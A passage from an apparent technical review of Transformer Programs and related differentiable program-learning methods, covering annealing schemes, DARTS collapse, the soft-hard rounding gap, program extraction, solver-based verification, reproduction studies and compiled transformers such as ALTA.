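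| Smooth transition | Uncertainty-aware attention | Position-aware attention | Accuracy (%) | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | – | 76.44 | 1,334 |
| Yes | – | – | 73.61 | 920 |
| – | Yes | – | 77.34 | 896 |
| – | – | Yes | 76.26 | 1,028 |
| Yes | Yes | – | 78.25 | 850 |
| Yes | – | Yes | 75.01 | 939 |
| – | Yes | Yes | 78.62 | 938 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 80.80 | 894 |

The transition lowers accuracy by 2.8 points by itself but raises it by 2.2 points when added to the other two changes. Its average effect over all four comparisons is −0.2 points, compared with +3.4 for uncertainty-aware attention and +1.3 for position-aware attention. The transition raises accuracy in both comparisons that include uncertainty-aware attention and lowers it in the other two. Perhaps the score-based attention gives gradients a second path when sparsemax has cut off the first.

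It may also be due to chance, since the paper reports one figure per combination. When Lee and colleagues trained ordinary Transformer Programs on the same task, which they call frequency ranking, accuracy varied by 1.5 points across five random starts.

The effect on program length looks clearer, with a drop from 1,334 lines to 920. But uncertainty-aware attention alone gives an even shorter program, and the transition removes only 44 to 89 lines when either of the other changes is present.

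The code gets shorter when several query values point to the same key value, because they can then share an if-statement. The predicate matrix is no sparser, since every row of a finished matrix contains exactly one 1 however the model was trained. Lai-Dang and colleagues print one head from the double-histogram task (counting how many distinct tokens share a frequency) in which eight positions need seven branches in the baseline program and four in the adaptive one. Shared rows may reflect a simpler rule, or nothing in training may have required the rows to differ.

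Zhang and colleagues shortened programs more directly, by adding a small penalty on the absolute size of the output layer's weights in an oversized Discrete Transformer. On three tasks, the extracted programs shrank from 78 to 22 lines, from 85 to 42 and from 96 to 34, and the extraction error stayed below 0.01.

Training a model with sparsemax from beginning to end would separate the effect of the transition from that of sparsemax itself. *Adaptive Transformer Programs* says in its appendix that the Most-Freq table includes this comparison, and that fixed sparsemax was sparser but less accurate than fixed Gumbel-Softmax. The table has no row for fixed sparsemax and no measure of sparsity, so no published numbers support the claim. Another table is meant to compare three kinds of attention, but its figures for uncertainty-aware attention are those of the full method with all three changes.

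### A weak baseline

Results on other tasks, again with all three changes, are mostly close to the baseline in accuracy:

| Task | Baseline accuracy (%) | Adaptive accuracy (%) | Baseline lines | Adaptive lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double histogram | 66.78 | 91.81 | 586 | 513 |
| Sorting | 99.98 | 99.86 | 945 | 895 |
| Brackets of two types | 97.98 | 98.14 | 1,316 | 1,065 |
| Question types (TREC) | 84.2 | 83.6 | 5,520 | 827 |
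| Sentiment (MR) | 77.1 | 77.9 | 3,972 | 773 |
| Subjectivity (Subj) | 92.3 | 90.4 | 3,065 | 1,954 |

The 25-point gain on the double histogram is by far the largest, but it is measured against an unusually poor baseline. Friedman and colleagues reported 98.40% for the original method on this task, and Lee and colleagues' best ordinary Transformer Program reached 98.41%. Both are well above the adaptive method's 91.81%.

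Training may explain part of the difference. Lai-Dang and colleagues list 10,000 training examples for the task, which gives about 5,000 steps over 250 epochs, while Friedman and colleagues' models trained for about 8,000 steps. Lai-Dang and colleagues also describe a grid search over model sizes for the adaptive programs, but don't say whether they ran the same search for the baseline. Neither explanation is certain, because the baselines on the other tasks are close to the original results.

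The adaptive method still loses accuracy on longer inputs. On string reversal, accuracy falls from 99.99% with up to eight tokens to 83.11% with up to 16, and to 59.35% when the vocabulary also doubles to 16. Lai-Dang and colleagues report that ordinary Transformer Programs lose more.

### An independent test

Lee and colleagues implemented the adaptive method themselves and trained it on frequency ranking. They also tried a cyclic schedule, in which the temperature goes through three cycles instead of falling once. The table gives the final token accuracy over the same five random starts:

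| Training | Mean (%) | Lowest (%) | Highest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 20,000 examples requested | 81.78 | 80.90 | 82.40 |
| Ordinary, 50,000 examples requested | 69.16 | 68.01 | 70.11 |
| Adaptive method | 64.98 | 60.13 | 68.91 |
| Cyclic temperature | 55.38 | 47.63 | 59.33 |

The worst ordinary run with 20,000 examples beat the best adaptive run by 12 points, so random variation can't explain the difference. Something in the adaptive setup made training worse, but the experiment doesn't show what.

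All three changes were present at once, along with modified categorical and numerical embeddings. The models had four layers and 16 heads per layer, while Lai-Dang and colleagues had searched over two or three layers with four or eight heads. The cyclic schedule started at 2 instead of 3, and Lee and colleagues note that they did not separate its effect from that of the data. The data can have a large effect, since ordinary training scored almost 13 points lower when 50,000 examples were requested.

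That last result is surprising. The larger request left 40,500 training examples after deduplication and splitting, instead of 16,200. Over 250 epochs, the model therefore took about two and a half times as many steps, and the temperature fell more slowly per step. Slower annealing helped the Neural Language Interpreter and the Discrete Transformer, but here it came with much lower accuracy. One possible cause is that a longer cold phase gives a good soft solution more time to deteriorate, but Lee and colleagues do not test this.

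The evidence for the smooth transition is therefore thin. Its best result is a gain of about two points in one combination on one task, and the only independent test found that the whole package made performance much worse. Zhang and colleagues obtained accurate programs with it, but they compared network sizes and annealing lengths, not relaxations, so ordinary Gumbel-Softmax might have worked as well.

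### Separate and learned temperatures

The second quantity to anneal can be another temperature instead of a mix of relaxations. The Neural Language Interpreter anneals one temperature for choosing program tokens and another for executing them. With exponential decay, the execution temperature reaches 1 halfway through the annealing, and the token temperature reaches 1 three quarters of the way through. Execution therefore sharpens first, while the choice of tokens is still open. This order makes sense because it is hard to choose a token before its effect is stable.

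*Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* also tests the model without the noisy relaxation in each part. Average accuracy on new kinds of program across three tasks fell from 97% to 5% without it in the interpreter, and to 76% without it in the part that writes the program. The execution temperature may therefore deserve more attention than the token temperature. But the annealing experiments changed the length of both schedules together, so they don't show whether the order of annealing matters.

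*Salient Knowledge Pathways* lowers the Gumbel temperature while raising a second parameter from 0.3 to 0.6 to make a later attention component progressively sparser. Both follow fixed schedules, so they keep changing even if the model isn't ready.

Learning the temperature would in principle remove the need for a schedule. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* notes that a learned temperature acts as a form of entropy regularisation, letting the model adjust how confident its samples are. In practice it can fail. *SEQ^3* (2019), a model that learns to compress sentences, computed its temperature from the state h of the network:

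$$\tau(h) = \frac{1}{\log(1 + \exp(w^\top h)) + \tau_0}$$

Here w is a trained vector, and τ₀ keeps the temperature below 1/τ₀. The model drifted towards that limit and training became unstable. Setting τ₀ above 1 helped, but the final model used a fixed temperature of 0.5. Correia and colleagues had more success learning how sparse each attention head should be, but unlike a program, their translation models didn't have to finish with one-hot choices. The training loss doesn't guarantee that a learned temperature will fall far enough to produce such choices.

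### Bilevel optimisation

Two-level annealing is easy to confuse with bilevel optimisation, which means solving one optimisation problem inside another. The best-known example in neural networks is differentiable architecture search, or DARTS, published in 2018. DARTS designs a network by choosing an operation for each connection from a set of candidates, such as a convolution, a pooling step or a skip connection that passes its input on unchanged. During the search, each connection computes a softmax-weighted mix of all the candidates. Afterwards, DARTS keeps only the strongest ones.

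If a stands for the logits that determine the structure and w for the ordinary weights, the nested problem is

$$\min_a\; L_{\text{val}}(w^*(a),\,a) \qquad \text{where} \quad w^*(a) = \arg\min_w L_{\text{train}}(w, a)$$

The inner problem fits a given structure's weights to the training data. The outer problem picks the structure whose fitted weights do best on separate validation data, so memorising the training set isn't enough for a structure to be picked.

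Solving the inner problem fully for every change in a would take far too long. DARTS replaces the solution with a single gradient step, w′ = w − ξ∇_w L_train(w, a), where ξ is the step size. The chain rule then gives the gradient for the structure:

$$\nabla_a L_{\text{val}}(w', a) \;-\; \xi\,\nabla^2_{a,w} L_{\text{train}}(w, a)\,\nabla_{w'} L_{\text{val}}(w', a)$$

The first term is the direct effect of changing the structure, and the second is the indirect effect through how the weights would adapt. DARTS estimates the second term by comparing the training gradient with respect to a at two slightly different settings of w. One round of updates to structure and weights then takes five gradient computations instead of one. A faster version sets ξ to zero, which removes the second term and reduces the count to two.

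Zhang and colleagues describe their annealing from the perspective of differentiable architecture search, but they fit structure and weights together on one training loss, as do Friedman and colleagues. Both groups therefore solve a single-level optimization problem, no matter how many quantities the annealing schedule changes.

A bilevel version of a Transformer Program would treat the gates and predicate matrices as structure, and the classifier and lookup-table networks as weights. The look-ahead might help when a choice becomes useful only after the classifier adapts to it. But the harder dependencies are between choices, such as between the first head's selections and the second head's key gate in the pattern-completion program. Both choices are part of the structure, so the look-ahead holds one fixed while estimating the gradient for the other.

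### How DARTS collapses

DARTS has a well-known failure in which the search selects too many skip connections. A skip connection works from the first step because it has no weights to train, whereas a convolution begins with random weights and adds mostly noise. The search therefore raises the logits of the skip connections early. The convolutions then get less weight in the mix, receive smaller gradients and learn more slowly, which increases the skip connections' advantage. The final network can consist mostly of skip connections and perform badly, even though the validation loss of the mixed network kept improving.

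The same conditions exist in program learning. In the pattern-completion program, the token variable is correct from the start, while the first head's output is nearly random, so a gate that compares them early will tend to favour the token. Switching to sparsemax soon afterwards could lock in that preference, which is another reason to be wary of a transition that is half complete after 15% of training.

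Researchers have proposed several remedies for DARTS:

- Stop the search early, for example when the number of skip connections passes a limit.
- Randomly disable skip connections at the beginning and gradually stop doing so, which gives the other operations time to learn.
- Give each operation its own weight between 0 and 1, so that one can gain without another losing.
- Regularise the ordinary weights more strongly, or add random perturbations to the structure during the search.
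- Track the curvature of the validation loss with respect to the structure logits, and stop when it rises sharply.

Curvature matters because the search ends by rounding soft choices to hard ones. Near a minimum, moving the structure by a small vector d changes the loss by about ½dᵀHd, where H is the matrix of second derivatives, so rounding can raise the loss a lot when curvature is high. Gumbel noise already perturbs the choices in a Transformer Program during training, which gives some protection against this without a second level of optimization.

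The most promising remedy to carry over seems to be disabling the easy option. Hiding the token variable from the second head's key gate in a random share of the early training steps could give the first head's output a regular gradient. The local optimum would remain, because the first head still has to learn something useful, but the gate would be less likely to settle early on the wrong variable.

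### The price of extra settings

An ordinary annealing schedule requires three numbers: the starting temperature, the final temperature and the length. The smooth transition adds τ₁ and τ₂, unless they are tied to the two ends of the schedule. Cyclic annealing adds the number of cycles. Using separate temperatures for two parts of a model adds another starting temperature and another final temperature, even if both schedules have the same length. Bilevel optimisation adds a learning rate for the structure and the share of data to hold out for validation. DARTS also has a look-ahead step, but it is normally set equal to the learning rate of the weights, so it isn't another number to choose.

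Suppose someone tries three values of every setting, with five random starts each. Lee and colleagues' estimate for their baseline experiments works out at roughly 7 to 12 minutes of GPU time per run. At that rate, a full search would take:

| Scheme | Settings | Runs | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One temperature | 3 | 135 | 16–26 |
| Smooth transition tied to the ends | 3 | 135 | 16–26 |
| Cyclic temperature | 4 | 405 | 49–78 |
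| Smooth transition with its own τ₁ and τ₂ | 5 | 1,215 | 150–230 |
| Two temperatures, one shared length | 5 | 1,215 | 150–230 |
| Bilevel without look-ahead | 5 | 1,215 | 290–470 |
| Bilevel with look-ahead | 5 | 1,215 | 730–1,170 |

In the bilevel rows, time is assumed to be proportional to the number of gradient computations. A random search over the same ranges would need far fewer runs, but the ranking would be similar.

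These hours could instead be used for more random starts with ordinary annealing. The 1,080 extra runs needed to tune τ₁ and τ₂ are enough for 216 more batches of five. A fair test of the smooth transition would use the same number of runs, data and architecture for both methods, and include a third condition that uses sparsemax throughout training.

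## Extracting the program and finding out why it fails

When annealing ends, each selection should put nearly all its weight on one option, and a fixed procedure can then convert the network into code. The code is sometimes far less accurate than the network was during training. The cause may be the architecture, the training or the data, and each needs a different fix.

### From logits to code

The conversion that Friedman and colleagues use for Transformer Programs has five steps:

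1. Switch off the Gumbel noise and take the argmax of every gate, every predicate row and every row of attention scores.
2. Write each predicate matrix as a function with one branch per query value, and merge the branches that point to the same key value.
3. Run each lookup-table network on all its possible inputs and write down the outputs. The most common output becomes the default, so only the exceptions need their own lines.
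4. Replace the integers that encode tokens with the tokens themselves, and delete any code that can never run.
5. Save the classifier's weights as a table of decimal numbers.

In the pattern-completion program, the second head's predicate becomes

```
def second_head(token, previous):
    if token == "a": return previous == "a"
    if token == "b": return previous == "b"
    if token == "c": return previous == "c"
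    if token == "d": return previous == "d"
    return previous == "padding"
```

The ten rows of the matrix need only five lines, because the six rows that hardly matter all point at the padding marker. Merging and deleting code shortens larger programs much more. The best program for checking one type of bracket shrank from 9,975 lines to 892.

The three versions to test are now the soft model, the hard model and the extracted program. A drop in performance from the soft model to the hard one is the soft-hard gap. If the hard model and the extracted program disagree, the conversion has a bug or has lost precision. In one program that Lee and colleagues examined, the two highest answer scores were 13.771 and 13.766, so a weight table with too few decimals could have changed the answer.

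This last comparison matters more for the Discrete Transformer. Zhang and colleagues fit short formulas to its MLPs and drop variables with small output weights, so their code only approximates the hard model.

### Why a good mixture can round to a bad program

Adding one step to the running example is enough to show the problem. Step 1 reads one of three variables, which hold 3, 7 and 1. Step 2 either keeps the result or adds 5 to it. The right answer is 7, so the correct program reads the 7 and keeps it.

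Suppose a plain softmax has settled on weights of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 in step 1, and 0.54 for "keep" and 0.46 for "add 5" in step 2. Step 1 outputs 4.7, step 2 adds 0.46 × 5 = 2.3, and the result is exactly 7. The loss and its gradient are both zero, so training stops. Rounding then gives:

| Choices made hard | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 | 0 |
| Step 1 only | 5.3 | 2.9 |
| Step 2 only | 4.7 | 5.3 |
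| Both | 3.0 | 16 |

The two rounding errors, −1.7 and −2.3, have the same sign, so they add up before the loss squares them. Hardening one choice at a time would therefore have underestimated their combined effect on the loss.

Both choices in this example were nearly tied, which is a warning sign. But similar options can also lose because they split the weight between them. This happens in logic gate networks, where each neuron chooses one of 16 Boolean functions of two inputs, A and B, and training relaxes the choice with a softmax. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025) describes a neuron with a weight of 0.4 on "output A", 0.3 on "output B" and 0.3 on "A or B". Its outputs for the four possible inputs are 0, 0.6, 0.7 and 1, which is closest to "A or B", but the argmax is "output A". In a Transformer Program, two heads that both copy the previous token could split a gate's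 weight and lose to a third variable.

Even choices that are almost certain can round badly if there are many of them. Suppose 100 components each add either 0 or 1 to the output, and the right answer is 1. If each puts a weight of 0.01 on adding 1, the soft output is 1. But each puts a weight of 0.99 on adding 0, so the output after rounding is 0. Gerlach (2026) proved in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* that this can happen under a broad class of losses. As the number of neurons grows, the soft network's choices can come arbitrarily close to one-hot while the rounded network stays worse than the best hard network by a fixed amount, even if the soft network has the lowest possible loss.

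The hard model therefore needs testing even when confidence in each selection is high. In experiments on image classifiers, Gerlach found that the entropy of a neuron's choice was a poor predictor of how much the loss would change if that choice were made hard. Multiplying the gradient of the loss with respect to the neuron's output by the change in output that hardening would cause gave a better prediction. This method would still fail in the two-step example, where the gradient is zero, so the predicted change is zero for both steps.

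### Training with hard choices

The soft-hard gap shrinks if the network makes hard choices during training. *Mind the Gap* (Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues, 2025) added Gumbel noise and a straight-through estimator to logic gate networks that classify small images. This removed 98% of the gap, which had been about three percentage points of accuracy, and made training up to 4.5 times faster.

They explain the improvement by expanding the average loss under noise. With a softmax at temperature τ, the noise adds approximately

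$$\frac{\pi^2}{12\,\tau^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$$

to the loss, where H is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the scaled logits. Training therefore favours flat regions, where rounding does less harm. The formula leaves out terms of order 1/τ³, so it is a good approximation only at high temperatures, and at τ = 0.1 the missing terms could be larger than the one it keeps. Still, the curvature that Yousefi and colleagues measured did fall as they lowered τ.

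If the forward pass uses the argmax without noise, as in *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks* (2026), training already runs the final circuit, so the gap is zero by construction. The circuit may still perform badly. In *Differentiable Logic Synthesis* (2026), a model that learned Boolean functions through hard, noisy choices settled early on a poor set of operations and stalled at 88.5% accuracy, while a soft method with annealing reached 100%.

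### The gap in Transformer Programs

Lee and colleagues measured how extraction affects the accuracy of Transformer Programs, which train on soft choices. One of their models learned to add one- and two-digit numbers. At epoch 71 of a 500-epoch run, the soft model got 90.50% of examples entirely right. The program extracted from the same checkpoint gave the right digits in only 14.16% of 5,000 examples.

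Temperature is a likely explanation for the drop. If the usual schedule from 3.0 to 0.01 covered the whole run, τ was still about 1.3 at epoch 71, and most selections were blends. The two figures also come from slightly different scoring rules, but that can't explain the drop, because the soft model's rule was stricter and also required the unused positions after the answer to be correct.

Continuing the annealing helped, but the run finished at 56.12%, still below the soft model's accuracy. A run from another random start had a lower peak accuracy as a soft model but finished at 69.60%, the best final result in that experiment. Choosing the run with the best soft model would therefore have missed the best final result.

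The double histogram task, which asks how many distinct tokens share each token's frequency, shows the same loss more starkly. Models trained from five random starts all exceeded 99.89% sequence accuracy while their choices were still soft, but their final programs scored 32.0%, 77.3%, 92.1%, 96.9% and 100%. The models that lost accuracy must have depended on blends that no hard choice could reproduce.

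Soft accuracy is therefore a poor guide to when to stop training or which checkpoint to keep. Testing the hard model regularly takes only some extra forward passes. Lee and colleagues use the last checkpoint of a fully annealed run as their standard.

### Partly right answers

Accuracy also depends on what counts as correct. Friedman and colleagues reported token accuracy, the share of individual output tokens that are right. Lee and colleagues reported both measures for nine tasks, with 48 model sizes and five random starts each. That makes 2,160 training runs, which they estimate took about 260 to 415 GPU hours. The table gives their best model for each task next to the 2023 results:

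| Task | Token accuracy, 2023 (%) | Token accuracy, 2026 (%) | Sequence accuracy, 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Sorting | 99.83 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Reversal | 99.79 | 99.96 | 99.79 |
| Brackets of one type | 99.30 | 99.89 | 98.60 |
| Double histogram | 98.40 | 98.41 | 97.45 |
| Brackets of two types | 99.09 | 99.35 | 95.75 |
| Addition with hints | – | 91.52 | 39.66 |
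| Frequency ranking | 75.69 | 82.89 | 16.45 |
| Addition | – | 75.12 | 2.73 |

The hints are letters that mark each digit's position. Input lengths and vocabularies differ somewhat between the two studies, so small differences between the token columns mean little.

Token accuracy doesn't determine sequence accuracy, because errors can cluster in a few answers or spread across many. If a program got each of seven tokens right 82.89% of the time, independently, 27% of its answers would be entirely correct. For the frequency-ranking program the figure is 16.45%, so its errors are spread over most of the answers, usually one or two in each. The same calculation for the double histogram gives 89%, but the actual figure is 97.45%, so its errors are concentrated in a few inputs.

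### Searching for counterexamples

A program can score perfectly on a test sample and still make rare errors. If it passes 2,000 random tests, its error rate could still be as high as 0.15% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). The histogram task has 335,922 possible inputs, so that rate would mean about 500 wrong answers. One histogram model failed on only 42 inputs, and a random sample of 2,000 would include none of them 78% of the time.

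Lee and colleagues therefore used a solver, Z3, to search at each input length for an input on which the program violates the task's specification. The verification tool built around Z3 then runs the Python program on that input. If the answer is correct, the tool excludes the input and searches again, up to 20 times. If Z3 proves no violation exists, the program is correct at that length, provided the logical constraints given to Z3 accurately describe both the program and the task.

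The search found errors in programs with excellent test scores:

| Task | Sequence accuracy on the test sample (%) | Input | Program's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 100.00 | 3 3 3 3 3 3 | 1 3 3 3 3 3 | 3 3 3 3 3 3 |
| Reversal | 99.79 | 3 1 3 | 3 3 3 | 3 1 3 |
| Addition, improved training | 76.30 | 19 + 22 | 31 | 41 |
| Addition with hints, improved training | 84.22 | 9 + 99 | 107 | 108 |

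Some of these point to a cause. The addition program dropped a carry. A program for two types of bracket correctly marked a string as invalid, then labelled it valid but incomplete after the next bracket, even though adding brackets can't make an invalid string valid. The program apparently didn't pass the error signal on.

Solvers slow down quickly as inputs get longer. For the double histogram, checking inputs of six values took about 100 minutes. With seven values, the solver hadn't finished after eight hours, so Lee and colleagues ran the program on all 279,936 inputs instead and found no errors. Running every input also becomes impractical, because each extra position multiplies the number of inputs by the vocabulary size. With 16 positions and 16 symbols, there are about 2 × 10¹⁹ inputs.

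A verdict also applies only to the input lengths and properties that were checked. The double histogram program was trained on inputs of up to eight values but tested exhaustively only on inputs of up to seven. The specification for frequency ranking left out the order of tied values, so a program that put them in the wrong order could still have satisfied it.

### Three causes and a test for each

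Once there is a wrong answer to explain, it helps to separate the loss of the best possible program from the shortfall of the one that training produced. If a star marks the lowest loss that any setting of the model can reach, Gerlach divides the shortfall into three parts:

$$L_{\text{hard}} - L^*_{\text{hard}} = \underbrace{(L_{\text{soft}} - L^*_{\text{soft}})}_{\text{training}} + \underbrace{(L^*_{\text{soft}} - L^*_{\text{hard}})}_{\text{relaxation}} + \underbrace{(L_{\text{hard}} - L_{\text{soft}})}_{\text{rounding}}$$

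If even the best hard model makes errors, the architecture can't express the program. If the best hard model is correct but the trained one isn't, training failed to find it, whichever of the three parts the error comes from. In the two-step example, the whole shortfall of 16 comes from rounding. The Discrete Transformer that failed to learn motion in a magnetic field had a large training loss and no visible rounding loss.

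All these losses are averages over the data, so they can't measure errors on cases missing from the data. Missing data is therefore a third possible cause.

#### Can the architecture express the program?

The most direct test is to write a correct program by hand within the architecture's rules. Lee and colleagues built such reference programs for seven tasks:

| Task | Layers | Method |
|---|---|---|
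| Histogram | 1 | Count matching tokens |
| Reversal | 2 | Find the end, compute the mirror position, copy |
| Sorting | 3 | Count each value, add up the counts, look up the answer |
| Brackets, one or two types | 6 | Track the balance and match brackets |
| Addition of n-digit numbers | n + 2 | Pass carries from column to column |
| Frequency ranking | 2 | Count, find first positions, look up the answer |

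Addition needs so many layers because of columns that sum to 9. A column that sums to 10 or more always produces a carry and one that sums to 8 or less never does, but a column that sums to 9 produces a carry only if it receives one from the column to its right. The reference program moves this carry information one column per layer.

A reference program shows that a solution exists, but a smaller one may exist too. The bracket programs use six layers, while the models in the main experiments had at most four, so Lee and colleagues also trained five six-layer models. On one type of bracket, the best of these reached 97.55%, compared with 98.60% for the smaller model. On two types, the best reached 96.50%, compared with 95.75%. Having too few layers was evidently not the main problem.

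A correct Transformer Program exists for frequency ranking, but the lookup tables in Friedman and colleagues' models may be too small to contain it. The program's lookup table grows roughly as N^V for N positions and V symbols, which is about 260,000 entries for eight positions and six symbols. The tables in their models read only two variables, so they have 64 entries when each variable has eight values. This is the only task where the architecture remains a serious possible explanation for the failure.

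#### Did training fail to find it?

Friedman and colleagues argued in 2023 that optimisation was the main obstacle. Their programs were mostly accurate on short inputs, and on named entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and organisations in news text) they had an F1 score of 76.1, against 70.5 for a standard transformer of similar size. On longer inputs with larger vocabularies, they fell behind standard transformers, by more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting, even though for many of these tasks one can write a Transformer Program that is always right.

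Their main example is reversal. In the correct program, one head copies the position of the end marker to every token, a lookup table subtracts the token's own position, and another head reads the token at the resulting position. Training from random weights failed to find this program because the model couldn't learn how to route the information. When the researchers set the attention choices and the lookup table's inputs by hand, two of three runs learned the 256-entry subtraction table almost perfectly.

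For any task with a reference program, setting parts of the known solution by hand can help show why training fails. The first step is to set every component and check that the hard model is correct. The second is to leave one component at a time random, as in earlier work, to find which one training can't recover. Trace supervision addresses this failure directly by also training the model on the correct intermediate steps.

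A simpler test is to compare random starts. If one run finds a correct program, the architecture can express it and the data are sufficient, so the other runs must have failed in training. This happened with the double histogram, where the starts that ended at 32% and 100% used the same architecture and training recipe. The obvious remedy is to change the training method. Lee and colleagues tried the adaptive method and a cyclic temperature on frequency ranking, but neither helped.

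#### Do the data lack the case?

The histogram program failed on seven copies of the digit 4 because it had no label for seven, since no training example required one. Such a failure is easy to mistake for a limit of the architecture, because no setting of the existing weights could have produced the right answer. The test is to check whether the failing case is missing or rare in the training data and, if so, add it and retrain.

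A model can fail on rare cases as well as on cases absent from its training data. The model with 42 errors failed on all six inputs with a count of seven, but it also failed on 36 of the 216 inputs with a highest count of six, even though it had a label for six. The training set that eliminated both kinds of error drew 45% of its examples from a generator of large counts.

The same remedy made sorting worse. Lee and colleagues' five sorting models had failed on an average of 11 of the 19,530 possible inputs. Adding inputs with many repeated values fixed the cases it targeted, such as six copies of the same digit, but raised the average to 48, apparently because the new examples displaced more varied ones. Adding difficult examples while keeping the original ones produced one model without errors, but the average across the five starts was still 15. That model was the only success in about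 30 retraining runs, so it may be due more to luck than to the data.

Addition shows how to combine the tests. Sampling more two-digit numbers, together with a larger dataset and larger variables, raised sequence accuracy from 2.73% to 58.48%, and further changes raised it to 76.30%. There are only 10,000 different sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and training called for 50,000 examples with repetition, so the program had probably seen most of the test questions before. It still got nearly a quarter of them wrong, so missing data is an unlikely explanation. The model also had four layers, as many as the reference program needs for two digits, so the most likely cause is training. However, the reference program solves a slightly easier version of the task because it pads its numbers to a fixed width.

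### Tracing a wrong answer

Readable code makes it possible to follow a single error to the line where it arises. For the input 1 3 4 3 4 4 4, the frequency-ranking program should output 4 3 1 but outputs 4 4 1. Lee and colleagues traced the second answer to one head, which correctly counts four occurrences of the digit 4. The classifier multiplies this count by a weight for each possible answer:

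| Contribution to the score | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything else | 15.894 | 15.797 |
| The count of 4 | −8.584 | −1.445 |
| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 |

Without the count, the correct answer would have scored slightly higher than the others. The count is right, but the classifier's weights turn it into a wrong answer. After retraining with more ties, more data and a different random start, the program output 4 1 1 for the same input, again because a correct count lowered the score of the correct answer.

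Such a trace shows where an error occurs, but not which of the three causes produced it. Different weights might have fixed this input and broken others. The trace also covers only a tiny part of a program with more than 2,000 lines.

### What other groups reproduced

Three groups of students have repeated the 2023 experiments. Oosterlaar, Beekman and colleagues, in *Learning Transformer Programs even better*, reran the best published settings and then searched a wider range of model sizes. Sochirca, Pocheva and colleagues, in *Reproduction Blog*, varied the size of the inputs and the amount of data. Menon and Beloglazov, in *Modular Counts, Smarter Programs*, added features that count tokens. With up to eight tokens and a vocabulary of eight, the original method gave these accuracies (%):

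| Task | Friedman and colleagues | Oosterlaar and colleagues | Sochirca and colleagues | Menon and Beloglazov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 100.00 | 99.99 | 99.95 | 99.95 |
| Sorting | 99.83 | 100.00 | 99.98 | 99.90 |
| Reversal | 99.79 | 99.89 | 99.74 | 99.71 |
| Double histogram | 98.40 | 99.67 | 64.11 | 99.88 |
| Frequency ranking | 75.69 | 82.39 | 82.07 | 72.95 |

Menon and Beloglazov describe their scores as sequence accuracy, but the scores are probably token accuracy. Their 72.95% on frequency ranking is close to the other groups' token accuracy and far above the 16.45% of answers that Lee and colleagues found to be entirely correct.

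Most of the results agree well. The exception is the double histogram, on which the baseline in the study of adaptive programs also scored only 66.78%. Lee and colleagues found that random starts matter a great deal on this task, but one unlucky run doesn't fully explain the low score, because Sochirca and colleagues trained six models at this size, with different amounts of data, and all of them scored between 63% and 68%. Either their runs shared a random start or some unreported setting differed.

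The decline on larger inputs is easier to reproduce. With up to 16 tokens and a vocabulary of 16, both Sochirca et al. and Menon and Beloglazov found accuracies of about 42% on reversal and 54% on frequency ranking. More data helped only in some cases. For reversal with 16 tokens and a vocabulary of eight, accuracy rose from 41% with 5,000 examples to 78% with 100,000, while frequency ranking stayed near 75%. If the number of epochs stayed the same, the larger datasets also meant more training steps and slower annealing, which may explain the gain instead.

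Menon and Beloglazov got their best result on the double histogram task at the largest size, where giving the model a running count of each token raised accuracy from 50.89% to 98.14%. With smaller vocabularies and the same length, the same feature lowered accuracy from 64.48% to 55.56%. They used one random start per condition, which is too few to attribute either change to the feature when results on this task vary so much.

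The addition task introduced by Oosterlaar and colleagues shows why a surprising result is a reason to check the test itself. Lee and colleagues reused the code that generates the task's examples and found that it treated each whole answer as a single token and never gave the second number more than one digit. Results from before and after the code was corrected aren't comparable.

The students also tested the claim that the code is readable. Oosterlaar and colleagues tried to work out the algorithms from the extracted programs and found the flow of information too hard to follow at scale. But a single head's predicate shows the whole rule in Sochirca and colleagues' program for shifting a string by one place.

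### What to report

A reader can judge a learned program only if its authors give:

- the accuracy of the hard model or the extracted program at the end of training, next to that of the soft model;
- the results of every random start, not just the best one;
- sequence accuracy as well as token accuracy, with a note on which positions count;
- the lengths, symbols and properties that a solver or an exhaustive run has checked.

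## Getting a program without relaxing the choices

Most of the failures described so far come from training with soft choices and hardening them later. Someone who already knows the program can compile it into weights without training, and someone who knows the correct intermediate results can train on those directly. Someone with only inputs and outputs can still train an ordinary transformer and decompile it afterwards, or search for the program without gradients.

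### Compiling a known program

Tracr turns a RASP program into weights, but RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input. Tracr's lookup tables also need an entry for every combination of input values. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) introduces a language and compiler without these two limits. An ALTA program compiles to a transformer that applies the same layer repeatedly, so a loop becomes multiple passes through that layer.

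ALTA stores each MLP as a list of rules instead of a full table. One of its programs computes parity, which is whether a string contains an even or odd number of 1s. It works from left to right, and one of its rules is:

```
if done == 0 and done_left == 1 and parity_left == 1 and parity == 0:
    parity = 1
```

Attention heads supply the two values from the position on the left. The compiler gives the rule one hidden unit, which adds up the one-hot entries for the four conditions, subtracts 3 and clips the result to between 0 and 1:

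$$h = \min(1, \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 - 3))$$

The unit outputs 1 if all four conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Its outgoing weights subtract 1 from the entry for "parity = 0" and add 1 to the entry for "parity = 1", so the result is still a one-hot vector.

A program needs rules only for the combinations of variable values that change something. Shaw and colleagues wrote a program for SCAN, a benchmark of commands such as "jump twice" that a model must translate into actions. Its variables have more than 10⁶⁰ possible combinations, but the compiled MLP needs fewer than 2,000 hidden units. The program needs many layers, though, up to 512 for the longest commands. Another program adds two N-digit numbers in N + 2 layers, and it made no errors in tests with up to 50 digits.

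Compiling an interpreter into the weights avoids recompiling them for every new program. The simplest interpreters run SUBLEQ, a language whose only instruction takes three addresses, a, b and c. It subtracts the number at a from the number at b, stores the result at b, and jumps to c if the result is zero or negative. With unlimited memory, this instruction can express any computation. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023) gives a construction for a looped transformer that runs SUBLEQ programs, with each pass reading the previous pass's output.

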